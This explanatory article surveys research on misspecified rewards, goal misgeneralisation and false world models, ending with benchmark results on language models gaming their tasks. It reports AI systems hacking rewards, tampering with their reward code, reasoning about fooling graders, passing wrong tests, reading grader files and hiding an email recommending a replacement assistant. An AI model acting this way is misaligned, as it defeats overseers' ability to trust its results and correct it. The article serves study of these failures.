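# How capable agents behave when their objectives or world models are wrong

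## What it means for an agent's objective to be misspecified

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions to achieve some result. Its objective is misspecified when that result differs from the one its designers intended. Such an agent may still be extremely good at achieving the result it pursues.

The usual example of a misspecified objective is an agent that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people understand the aim as finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game does not directly reward progress round the course. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI's researchers assumed that a high score would reflect a good race. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) reports that the agent instead found an isolated lagoon where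 it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps to return just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, and more than any boat could score by completing the course normally.

The boat's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it observes. The *reward* is a number it receives as it acts, in this case the points scored. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns by trial and error and an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over the long run. *Training* is the period in which those adjustments happen, and *deployment* is the use of the policy afterwards. The situations an agent meets in deployment often differ from those it trained in. This difference is called a *distribution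 shift*, and moving the trained boat to a course with no lagoon would have been an example.

The *intended objective* is what the designer or user wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. Here it was to finish the race. The *proxy reward* is the score that stands in for that objective, which the agent trains on or is told to maximise. *Reward misspecification* means that the proxy reward ranks some outcomes differently from the intended objective, as when circling endlessly while on fire scores higher than finishing the race. *Reward hacking*, or *specification gaming*, is scoring well on the proxy reward in a way that fails the intended objective. Because misspecification is a property of the reward and hacking is something an agent does, a misspecified reward can do no harm for a long time if no agent reaches the outcomes it ranks wrongly.

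*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) uses a toy version of the race on a five-by-five board, where four arrow tiles mark the clockwise direction of travel. The agent loses 1 point per move and gains 3 for entering an arrow tile from the correct side. It can step onto a tile, step off and step on again, gaining 3 points for every 2 it loses. The true return, which the environment tracks separately and the agent can't see, stays at zero. Ten agents trained on the true return instead behaved as intended, while an agent trained only on the points, the proxy reward, discovers the exploit by itself. The board is the same in both cases, so the exploit results from the reward.

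According to OpenAI, designers use imperfect proxies that they can measure because it is often difficult or infeasible to capture exactly what people want. Sometimes, though, designers can state the real objective and detect when it has been met, but still cannot train on it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems, gives the example of NetHack, a dungeon game that the player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom and returning to the surface. A program can easily check for a win, but wins are so rare that a reward for winning alone gives an agent nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore commonly train on the game's score, and in a 2021 competition many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters. For language models, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists user ratings as a proxy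 for helpful conversation, and passing unit tests (small automatic checks on a piece of code) as a proxy for code that works.

Economists encountered this problem well before AI researchers did. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

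### Where the error lies

The boat went wrong because of its reward. Agents can also go wrong with a good reward, but everyday talk of "misaligned" AI tends not to distinguish the two cases. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, applies the word whenever behaviour diverges from what developers or users intended. This includes both a model that lies to serve some deeper goal and one that tells you to walk to the car wash to avoid traffic. The definition is fine, but it doesn't help much in predicting what an agent will do next or deciding what to repair, because both depend on where the error is.

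An agent's objective can be misspecified through an error in the reward. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) give the example of a student who gets credit for correct homework and copies a classmate's answers, earning the credit without learning the material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a similar experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. Neither failure comes from a lack of skill. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the fault to the task specification, not the learning algorithm, and point out that someone who only wanted to test the algorithm would count the exploit as a good sign.

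"Specification" here covers the environment as well as the reward. Dharna and colleagues doubt that the boat would have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had lacked a lagoon, so the layout of the course was part of the problem. The designers' own false beliefs can also end up in the reward. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was meant to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Its designer had been mistaken about the simulator's physics, which the robot exploited very well.

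The reward can also be right while the learned goal is wrong. This is *goal misgeneralisation*: an agent trained on a correct reward learns a different goal and pursues it competently in new situations. It can happen because several goals may fit the training situations equally well, and nothing in training forces a choice between them. For an everyday parallel, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point to human beings. Evolution selects for genetic fitness, yet people care more about food or love than about maximising the number of their descendants. The same authors use the term *behavioural objective* for the goal an agent appears to pursue, the one that best explains what it does, as opposed to the goal it trained for. (In their best-known case, an agent that trained to collect a coin runs past it to the end of the level.)

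Language models can also learn an unintended goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) showed the model Gopher ten worked examples of simple algebra, each with exactly two unknown values that the user had to supply when prompted. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher's response was "What's 6?" After the user replied that it was 6, its next response was the correct answer, 8. Its arithmetic was sound, but it had learned the goal of asking the user at least one question before answering. Shah and colleagues count behaviour as consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing that task well, so the model need not represent the goal internally or desire to reach it.

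An agent may have the right reward and the right goal but a false *world model*, which is its internal account of how its surroundings work and what its actions will lead to. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of hospitals, where staff often pass on key information by word of mouth. An AI system that sees only the digital records may have the same goal as the doctors and reason correctly from what it has read, but still make bad decisions because it lacks that information.

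Simple ignorance is a milder problem. The same paper gives the example of an AI system that tells a joke about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral. The user could correct this with one sentence. In the strict sense, *world-model misspecification* means that none of the hypotheses the agent can consider correctly describes how its environment works. If the hospital system were built on the fixed assumption that every instruction appears in the record, it could read records forever without suspecting that someone had given an instruction aloud.

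Some agents cause harm because they are not good enough at the job. For example, an AI system that cannot recognise sarcasm may pass on a joke about gluing cheese to pizza as serious cooking advice. The Google DeepMind paper classes the glue, the funeral and the hospital as "mistakes", meaning harms that the system did not know its outputs would cause. Since it attributes mistakes to a lack of capability or information, it treats more capable systems as a major part of the solution. That is surely right for the glue. In the hospital case, a more capable system might work out that the records are incomplete, but only if its model of the world allows for that possibility. Otherwise it will use the extra ability to make better plans based on the same false premise. This is a reason to distinguish a false world model from a lack of skill, even though neither involves any wish to do harm.

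The effects of a misspecified reward can't always be separated from the effects of how training generalises. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes an experiment in which researchers trained AI systems where small kinds of specification gaming were rewarded, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. Occasionally the systems went on to tamper with the code that computed their own reward. The flawed reward taught them the initial gaming, and they generalised from that to tampering.

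### Why skill makes it worse

A wrong reward, a wrong learned goal and a wrong world model all leave the agent's skill intact. An experiment by Shah and colleagues suggests that this skill does not guarantee sensible behavior.

In one experiment, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a simulated landscape, in an order it did not know at the start. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers later turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a loss of skill. When they instead replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it capably around the obstacles and incurred repeated penalties, even though it could observe its past reward. It finished with a score well below zero, whereas standing still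 or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. An anti-expert that is always wrong is a harsh test, so the result shows how bad the outcome can be when an agent competently pursues the wrong goal, not how bad it usually is.

A misspecified objective is generally more dangerous in a capable agent because reaching an extreme outcome takes skill, and an incompetent agent seldom gets far from where it began. Langosco and colleagues argue that incompetence carries only the risk of accidents, whereas an agent that capably pursues an incorrect goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. Krakovna and colleagues similarly argue that when a reward is even slightly misspecified, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm misses that solution and ends up closer to what the designer wanted. In the boat example, an agent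 that could not time its turns would have earned much less reward by staying in the lagoon.

Fixing one fault can make another worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers agents that plan ahead using an internal model of what their actions will do. If the part that scores the plans is biased, a more accurate world model may make matters worse, because the agent pursues the wrong goal more competently. When the world model is false, the danger is that a capable agent's mistakes look plausible. A hospital system that muddles its doses will alarm the first nurse who reads its output, whereas a more skilled system that is wrong about the patient will still produce a coherent, well-timed treatment plan.

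An agent's skill also hides the fault from anyone who looks only at the score. OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games. The agent's boat scored higher than human players without finishing the race, so it would look like the better racer to someone who saw only the scores.

OpenAI acknowledges that imperfect proxies often work well. As long as the proxy reward and the intended objective agree about everything the agent can reach, a more capable agent delivers more of what people wanted. People also disagree about how much a false picture of the world matters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that it is relatively implausible for a mistake by itself to cause severe harm, because ordinary safety engineering should catch it, with exceptions for research into dangerous new technologies and for military use. But it counts only harms from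 fairly short sequences of outputs as mistakes, so its argument may not apply to an agent that acts for weeks on a false premise.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence that, among current systems, more capable ones are more likely to exploit the feedback they get. Rogero, writing seven months later, found that their exploits had become more sophisticated, but that results were mixed on whether they reward hack more often.

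### Effort, sincerity and self-report

The boat kept circling, without detours towards the finishing line. This is *wholehearted pursuit*, which means consistent, competent effort towards one objective without hedging. The boat also did not pretend to be racing. A *sincere agent* hides nothing about its aims, and what it says matches what it takes itself to be doing. The opposite is *deceptive alignment*, in which an agent behaves well in training to protect a different goal. A *self-report* is an agent's own statement about its goals, past conduct or likely future conduct.

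The boat could not make such a statement. Dharna and colleagues write that the NetHack agents "did not know that this behavior was undesirable", and the same is presumably true of the boat. It is harder to say this of language models. Rogero reports that present-day agents sometimes reason explicitly, in their working notes, about how to fool the program that grades them, and sometimes cheat while referring to an instruction not to. So when a capable agent has a wrong reward, goal or world model, we need to ask what it will do, and also whether it knows that it is departing from what people wanted and whether it would say so if asked.

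## When maximising a flawed reward lowers the true one

Suppose a bus company has a budget of 10. It spends x on running buses, which it measures, and y on upkeep, which it doesn't. The true value of this spending is √x + √y, so both kinds matter and each has diminishing returns. The company gives the budget to an agent whose proxy reward is √x alone.

| Running buses (x) | Upkeep (y) | Proxy reward (√x) | True value (√x + √y) |
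|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The proxy rises at every step, but true value rises only until the money is evenly split, and by (8, 2) it has fallen back to where it started. Someone who checked only the early results would conclude that the proxy was working. At (2, 8), the company is short of buses, so moving a little money from upkeep to buses adds about twice as much value as it removes. At (8, 2), the same transfer removes about twice as much as it adds. Moving the last unit, from (9, 1) to (10, 0), adds 0.16 to the proxy but loses a whole point of value from upkeep. The agent has no reason to stop at (5, 5), since upkeep doesn't appear in its reward.

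### What happens to the things a proxy omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who values several attributes of the world and a robot whose reward depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, and each attribute has a floor below which it cannot go. They prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could move resources from it to a rewarded attribute and increase its reward, so it would not have finished optimising.

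This may do limited harm. In the bus example, upkeep cannot fall below zero, so true value cannot fall below 3.16. A company that started at (0, 10) would end up as well off as it began.

The paper's main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Suppose the company can sell its workshops to pay for extra buses, so that y can go below zero, and each unit below zero lowers the true value by one point. At x = 110 and y = −100, the proxy reward is 10.5 and the true value is −89.5. The further y can fall, the lower the true value can go.

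The theorem needs several assumptions. More of any attribute must always be better for the person and must always use up resources. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and the robot must optimise its reward fully. Finally, states that are too extreme in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of feasible states above any given level of value must be compact.) This last condition would fail if true value were x + y. Every way of spending the full budget would then be worth 10, so the agent could do no harm by shifting money around. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say the condition usually holds because of diminishing returns or rising costs.

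The model also applies to a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the scores on these four, and the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. A balanced system could score 5 on each, for a total of 20. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, maximising it gives a score of about 7.1 on each of those and zero on the others, for a total of about 14.1. A designer could easily end up with a proxy like this, because revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure.

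One remedy is to forbid the robot to change anything its reward omits. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but the bus company would be stuck at (2, 8), because it can only pay for more buses by cutting upkeep. People could instead revise the proxy as conditions change, rewarding more buses while they are scarce and stopping at (5, 5). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such revisions can guarantee steady improvement if the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can revise the proxy.

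### Other ways for a proxy to be wrong

A proxy can also fail even when it includes every aim. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, distinguish three types of error, using road traffic as an example. Suppose a city wants short commutes and little acceleration, since acceleration burns fuel. In a *misweighting* error, the proxy includes both aims but gives acceleration too little weight. In an *ontological* error, it uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of commute time. In a *scope* error, it measures the right thing over too small an area, so a city that monitors speed only on highways may push congestion onto local streets.

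Pan and colleagues trained agents on nine flawed proxies, using simulators of traffic, Covid policy and blood glucose as well as an Atari game. Five of the nine lowered the true reward: one of the four misweighted proxies, three of the four ontological ones and the only one with a scope error. Nine proxies are too few to show which type of error is worst, but the results do show that a flawed proxy can be harmless. In the Atari game, for example, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. The agents that did this best also flew past more checkpoints, which raised the game's own score.

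The traffic simulator gave a worse result. Here the proxy was average speed, and the agent controlled a few cars that were trying to join a highway. It learned to stop them on the on-ramp for good, because merging would have slowed the much more numerous cars already on the highway. Average speed went up, and so did the average commute. (Larger networks found this strategy and smaller ones did not, which is a matter for the next section.)

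### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Ideally, a designer could know in advance that a proxy was safe however the agent maximised it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a strict definition of such a proxy. The *value* of a policy under a reward function is its expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. A proxy is *hackable* if one policy has a higher value than another under the proxy but a lower value under the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is *unhackable*. A pair that ties under either reward does not make the proxy hackable.

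Whether a proxy is unhackable depends on which policies are available. The bus company's proxy would be unhackable if the company could choose only between (2, 8) and (5, 5), but adding (10, 0) makes it hackable.

Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy reward that gives 1 point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one, even though it ignores the kitchen.

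That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A *stochastic* policy chooses actions with set probabilities, while a *deterministic* policy always takes the same action in the same situation. Suppose one robot always cleans only the kitchen, and another cleans only the attic half the time and nothing otherwise. The kitchen robot is worth 1 point to the owner and the attic robot half a point. Under the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, the kitchen robot scores 0 and the attic robot scores half a point. The proxy is therefore hackable, because it ranks the attic robot higher even though that robot is worth less to the owner.

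The same thing happens in general because of how rewards add up. A policy's *visit counts* measure how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. The policy's value is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. Each policy is therefore a point in space and each reward function is a direction, and a policy's value depends on how far it lies in that direction. The stochastic policies fill a solid region of this space, so an agent at a point inside the region can move a little in any direction. Unless the proxy and the true reward point the same way, some small move will raise one and lower the other.

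Over all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same value. The first kind is no simpler than the true reward in any way that matters, and the second is useless. Considering only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because these still fill a solid region of the policy space.

Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic policies in a finite environment, has an unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor equivalent to the true reward. To find one, they gradually rotate the direction of the true reward until two policies it ranked differently first tie. No pair of policies has reversed order by then, so a reward function at that point is unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the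 original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Along a line, a reward can only rank the policies in one order, in the reverse order or all equally.

Even if an unhackable proxy exists, the designer may not have found it. Such a proxy can also leave out much of the task. A robot that earns points only for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, for example, has no reason to clean the kitchen. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in language models, where a flawed checker may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. If the fabricated argument is easier to produce, training is likely to favour it.

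On the other hand, the definition may be too demanding, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a disagreement between the proxy and true rewards even when it involves excellent behaviour that earns little proxy reward and that the agent would almost certainly never find. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. A proxy is hackable if some agent could hack it, which is only weak evidence that a particular agent is likely to.

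### How far to push an imperfect proxy

Even if almost every useful proxy is hackable, a designer can limit how hard the agent optimises it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) work out when to stop optimising. They treat policies as points and rewards as directions. In a finite environment, the points fill a solid with flat faces and deterministic policies at its corners. Training moves the agent's policy through this solid in the direction of the proxy reward.

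If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the first stretch through the interior raises both. When the agent reaches a face, it can't go through, so it moves along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy fastest. This new direction may be more than 90 degrees from the true reward, in which case the true reward starts to fall. Each further face forces another turn, which can also make the true reward fall. Diminishing returns caused the fall in the bus example. Here both rewards change at a constant rate along any straight line, so the fall comes entirely from the limits on what a policy can do.

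To see how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small artificial environments and tried ten proxies for each true reward, some closer to it than others. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. This figure depends on how they sampled the environments and rewards, so it is not an estimate for real systems, but it suggests the effect is common without being inevitable.

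Their stopping rule requires the designer to set an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If the agent is moving at an angle φ to the proxy, its direction could be up to φ + θ away from the true reward, which is certain to rise only while φ + θ is less than 90 degrees. The designer can check this by measuring how much proxy reward the agent gains per unit of distance, which is proportional to cos φ. The rule is to stop when this gain falls below sin θ times its maximum. If θ is 30 degrees, for example, training should stop once the proxy is rising at less than half its maximum rate.

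The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops training as soon as any possible true reward within the limit would start to fall, even if nearly all the others would keep rising. If the real angle is larger than the designer thought, the agent may do as badly as it would have without the rule.

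Even a very small angle between the true and proxy rewards can be dangerous. In *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, an agent spends most of its time in a common state, waiting for a rare chance to move to a stepping stone. The stepping stone gives a reward of −1 point, but it leads to a goal with a large reward, after which the agent starts again. If the goal gives 20 points and a round trip takes about a hundred steps, the agent earns roughly 0.2 points a step. But if the designer gives the stepping stone a proxy reward of 1 point because it leads somewhere good, the agent can earn 1 point a step by staying there forever. Its true reward is then −1 point a step, the worst possible result. The solid of available policies is so flat in this case that a slight change in the reward's direction moves the best policy from one corner to another.

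Van Roy sees the same confusion of means and ends in an experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers learned a reward function from people's choices between short clips of play. The player needs to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and people presumably preferred clips in which the player got closer to the key. The trained agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

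### Measuring a proxy against ordinary behaviour

Designers usually choose a proxy with some ordinary behaviour in mind. For example, average speed is a reasonable measure of traffic flow as long as people drive roughly as they do now. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a *base policy* that represents this ordinary behaviour, such as a model of how people normally drive. A reward function counts as a proxy if its correlation with the true reward, r, is positive across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

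Under this definition, not every disappointing result is a hack. If (2, 8) is the bus company's base policy, an agent that moves to (7, 3) achieves a true value of 4.38. This is below the best possible value but above the original 4.24, so the move isn't hacking, whereas moving to (10, 0) is. The definition also explains what went wrong on the on-ramp. Human drivers hardly ever stop there indefinitely, so a correlation based on normal driving provides almost no information about what happens when they do.

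Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true reward that a new policy gains over the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D))

Each gain is in standard deviations of the relevant reward under the base policy. D, the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy's visit counts differ from the base policy's. If r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and D is 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If D rises to 4 with the same proxy gain, the lower bound falls to −0.25, so improvement is no longer guaranteed. The result applies only if the new policy avoids anything that the base policy never does.

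One possible remedy is to train the agent on the proxy reward minus a penalty for departing from the base policy. Developers already use a similar penalty when they train language models on human feedback, but it compares the two policies' probabilities for individual actions. In the blood glucose simulator, that penalty can be small for a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time, even though the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range after many steps. A penalty based on how often each policy visits each state accounts for where the patient ends up.

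In the traffic simulator, the base policy had a true reward of −2,280, where numbers closer to zero mean shorter commutes. Training on the proxy alone lowered this to −57,380. Training with the best version of the visit-count penalty gave −1,150, close to the −930 from training on the true reward. But Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty's strength by checking which setting gave the most true reward, and a designer who can measure the true reward has little need for a proxy.

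Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy under the base policy, rather than relying on a single proxy. They train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of these functions. This amounts to maximising the proxy reward minus a penalty for departing from the base policy, as before, but with a smaller penalty for departures that the proxy itself accounts for.

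The resulting agents had better worst-case rewards than agents trained by Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and similar true rewards. The worst case can be unrealistic, though, and preparing for it can make an agent too cautious. Liu and colleagues therefore tried a version that considers only weighted sums of known features, such as commute time and acceleration. This version also shows which features the agent is most likely to sacrifice. Its advantage shrank, however, when the true reward depended on features the designer had not listed.

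Nobody still has a principled way to choose r when the true reward is unknown, and Liu and colleagues' procedure selected values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. The correlation also places no limit on how bad the true reward might be in situations the base policy never reaches. An agent could instead treat the proxy as evidence about what its designer wanted, an approach discussed later in connection with correction.

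### Errors that help, and errors that only slow learning

All these methods treat a disagreement between the proxy and the true reward as a danger. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that many disagreements do no harm and that some are useful. They study *policy gradient* methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, which adjust a model to make highly rewarded answers more likely. In the simplest version of their analysis, the push towards an answer is its current probability multiplied by the amount by which its reward exceeds the model's average.

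Suppose that the best answer to a question earns 1, a mediocre answer earns 0.8 and any other answer earns −1. At first the model gives the best answer 1 per cent of the time and the mediocre one 20 per cent of the time, so its average reward is −0.62. The push towards each answer is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds that average. This is 0.20 × 1.42, or about 0.28, for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 1.62, or about 0.016, for the best one. The model therefore learns to give the mediocre answer. Once it does so nearly every time, it rarely tries the best answer and learning almost stops.

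The reward in this example is completely accurate, so the model isn't hacking anything. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is initially rare enough. A proxy that wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 would lead the model to the best answer sooner. By the same logic, a proxy that overrates a bad answer can slow learning even if it still ranks the best answer first.

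Some errors in the proxy reward make almost no difference. If an answer's proxy reward is below the model's initial average, training will generally make that answer less likely, so it seldom matters exactly how low the reward is. Errors also matter little for answers that the model almost never gives, but this result covers a fixed amount of training, and the longer the training, the rarer the answer has to be. It therefore gives little assurance against an exploit that an agent finds only after a long search. The proofs also assume a much simpler model than a real language model, with a single prompt and no sampling noise.

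Shang and colleagues tested the idea on a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, by asking it to follow two instructions at once. One reward gave half a point for each instruction the model followed, and the other gave a point only if it followed both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one under the half-point reward, but learned both under the stricter reward. When the two instructions were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some cases, the half-point reward succeeded and the stricter one failed.

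They then trained four language models with 13 *reward models*, programs that learn from examples of human preferences how to score answers. Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it ranks a better answer above a worse one. Shang and colleagues found that this accuracy was a poor guide to how much the language models improved. A revised measure that ignored errors they expected to be harmless usually did better, but its correlation with the improvement was still below 0.4.

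## How greater capability changes the outcome

Pan and colleagues tested how capability affects an agent with a flawed reward by keeping each of their nine proxy rewards the same and changing only the agent. Their main measure of capability was the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand, depending on the simulator. They also trained some agents for longer and gave some agents finer control over their actions or better information.

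Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward. In four of the five cases where this lowered the true reward, the drop came suddenly once the network passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change a *phase transition*. On the highway, for example, agents with small networks let their cars merge, and only those with larger networks stopped them on the on-ramp. Testing only the small networks would have given little warning of this behavior.

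In the Covid simulator, the proxy covered public health and the economy but left out the political damage restrictions can cause. Larger networks imposed restrictions sooner, before many people were in intensive care, and so kept both illness and the average level of restriction low. Pan and colleagues count this as a loss of true reward, because people may resent restrictions when they see little sign of disease. Many health officials would presumably have preferred the larger networks' policy. A fall in true reward means only that the agent did worse by the researchers' standard, which is open to argument.

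Other kinds of capability had similar effects. In the traffic simulator, finer control of acceleration lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same. In the Atari game, longer training raised both rewards at first and then lowered the true one. More Covid testing, which gave the agent a better view of the epidemic, lowered the true reward only slightly. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect harmful agents automatically by comparing their choices with those of an agent that people had already checked. Each detector performed close to chance on at least one task.

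Language models show a similar rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one reward model in place of human judges and trained others to imitate its judgements. As they optimised language models against one of these imitations, the score from the original reward model rose and then fell. Larger language models scored higher overall but peaked after about the same amount of optimisation, so size alone did not make the problem worse.

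How far a designer can safely optimise against a reward model depends partly on how much human feedback the model was trained on. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. The best attainable gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by only about 40 per cent. Their theory also implies that ten times as much data justifies only a small, fixed increase in optimisation, regardless of the starting amount.

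### Reasoning training and reward hacking

In all these experiments, researchers optimised directly against the flawed reward. A company that deploys a language model worries instead that a model made more capable by training on other tasks may exploit a flawed task it has never seen. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings to test for this.

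| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Sharing a feedback link less often with hostile customers than with friendly ones |
| Data entry | Making up an answer to a task whose file is empty |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a replacement assistant |
| Sales | Logging an invalid sale to reach a quota |
| Easy coding problems | Submitting code that passes every test, including one that is wrong |
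| Hard coding problems | The same, with harder problems |
| Multiple choice with a revealed score | Choosing a wrong answer after learning that it will score highly |
| Multiple choice between actions | Choosing an undesirable action that carries a high reward |

The models included Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4, o3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. All the leading models gamed the task at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 did so the most and the two Claude models the least.

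*Reasoning training* is reinforcement learning in which a language model works through a problem in writing and earns reward for a correct result. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models from before and after this training: DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, and two versions of OLMo 3. The later model gamed more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32 to 170 per cent. The smallest increase was in OLMo 3, whose earlier version had already learned from other models' written reasoning.

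The average increase was 301 per cent in the three coding settings, which include data entry, and 43 per cent in the other five. Coding problems make up much of the material for reasoning training, so the models may have learned to exploit faulty tests there and then done the same in these settings. They may instead have learned a general way of reasoning that finds loopholes. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no access to the leading companies' training environments. Part of the increase reflects greater ability, since some earlier models could not get far enough in the data-entry task to game it.

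Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models the researchers tested this way gamed more often at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models gamed as much or more when they did not reason at all.

Telling models not to use the specific exploit helped more. It reduced gaming in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had a low rate to start with. Gaming almost disappeared in the sales setting but fell much less in the coding ones. However, a user would rarely know in advance which exploit to forbid.

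Results on newer models suggest that similarly skilled models can differ widely in how often they game their tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step data and programming tasks that offered shortcuts, such as reading answers from the grader's files. DeepSeek-V3 took a shortcut in 0.6 per cent of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained from the same base model by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 per cent, although it completed only slightly more of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 both completed about 88 per cent of the tasks, but Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts, while o3, in which the evaluator METR had also found reward hacking, took them in 11.8 per cent of runs.

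Thaman then lengthened the typical honest solution from 12 actions to 23 and left the shortcuts unchanged. All 13 models took more shortcuts. Opus 4.5's rate rose from zero to 1.2 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from zero to 1.8 per cent. The pattern across all the models is statistically reliable, though neither of these two increases is reliable alone. A model may therefore avoid shortcuts on easy tasks only because they don't save enough work. A few changes to the environment to remove the shortcuts cut the average rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent and barely affected how many tasks the models completed.

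*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found, by contrast, less reward hacking in stronger models. Zhao and colleagues gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a simple file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Zhao and colleagues measured reward hacking by the gap between the two scores. The models included GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Almost every model did well on the visible tests, and the stronger ones had smaller gaps, though never zero.

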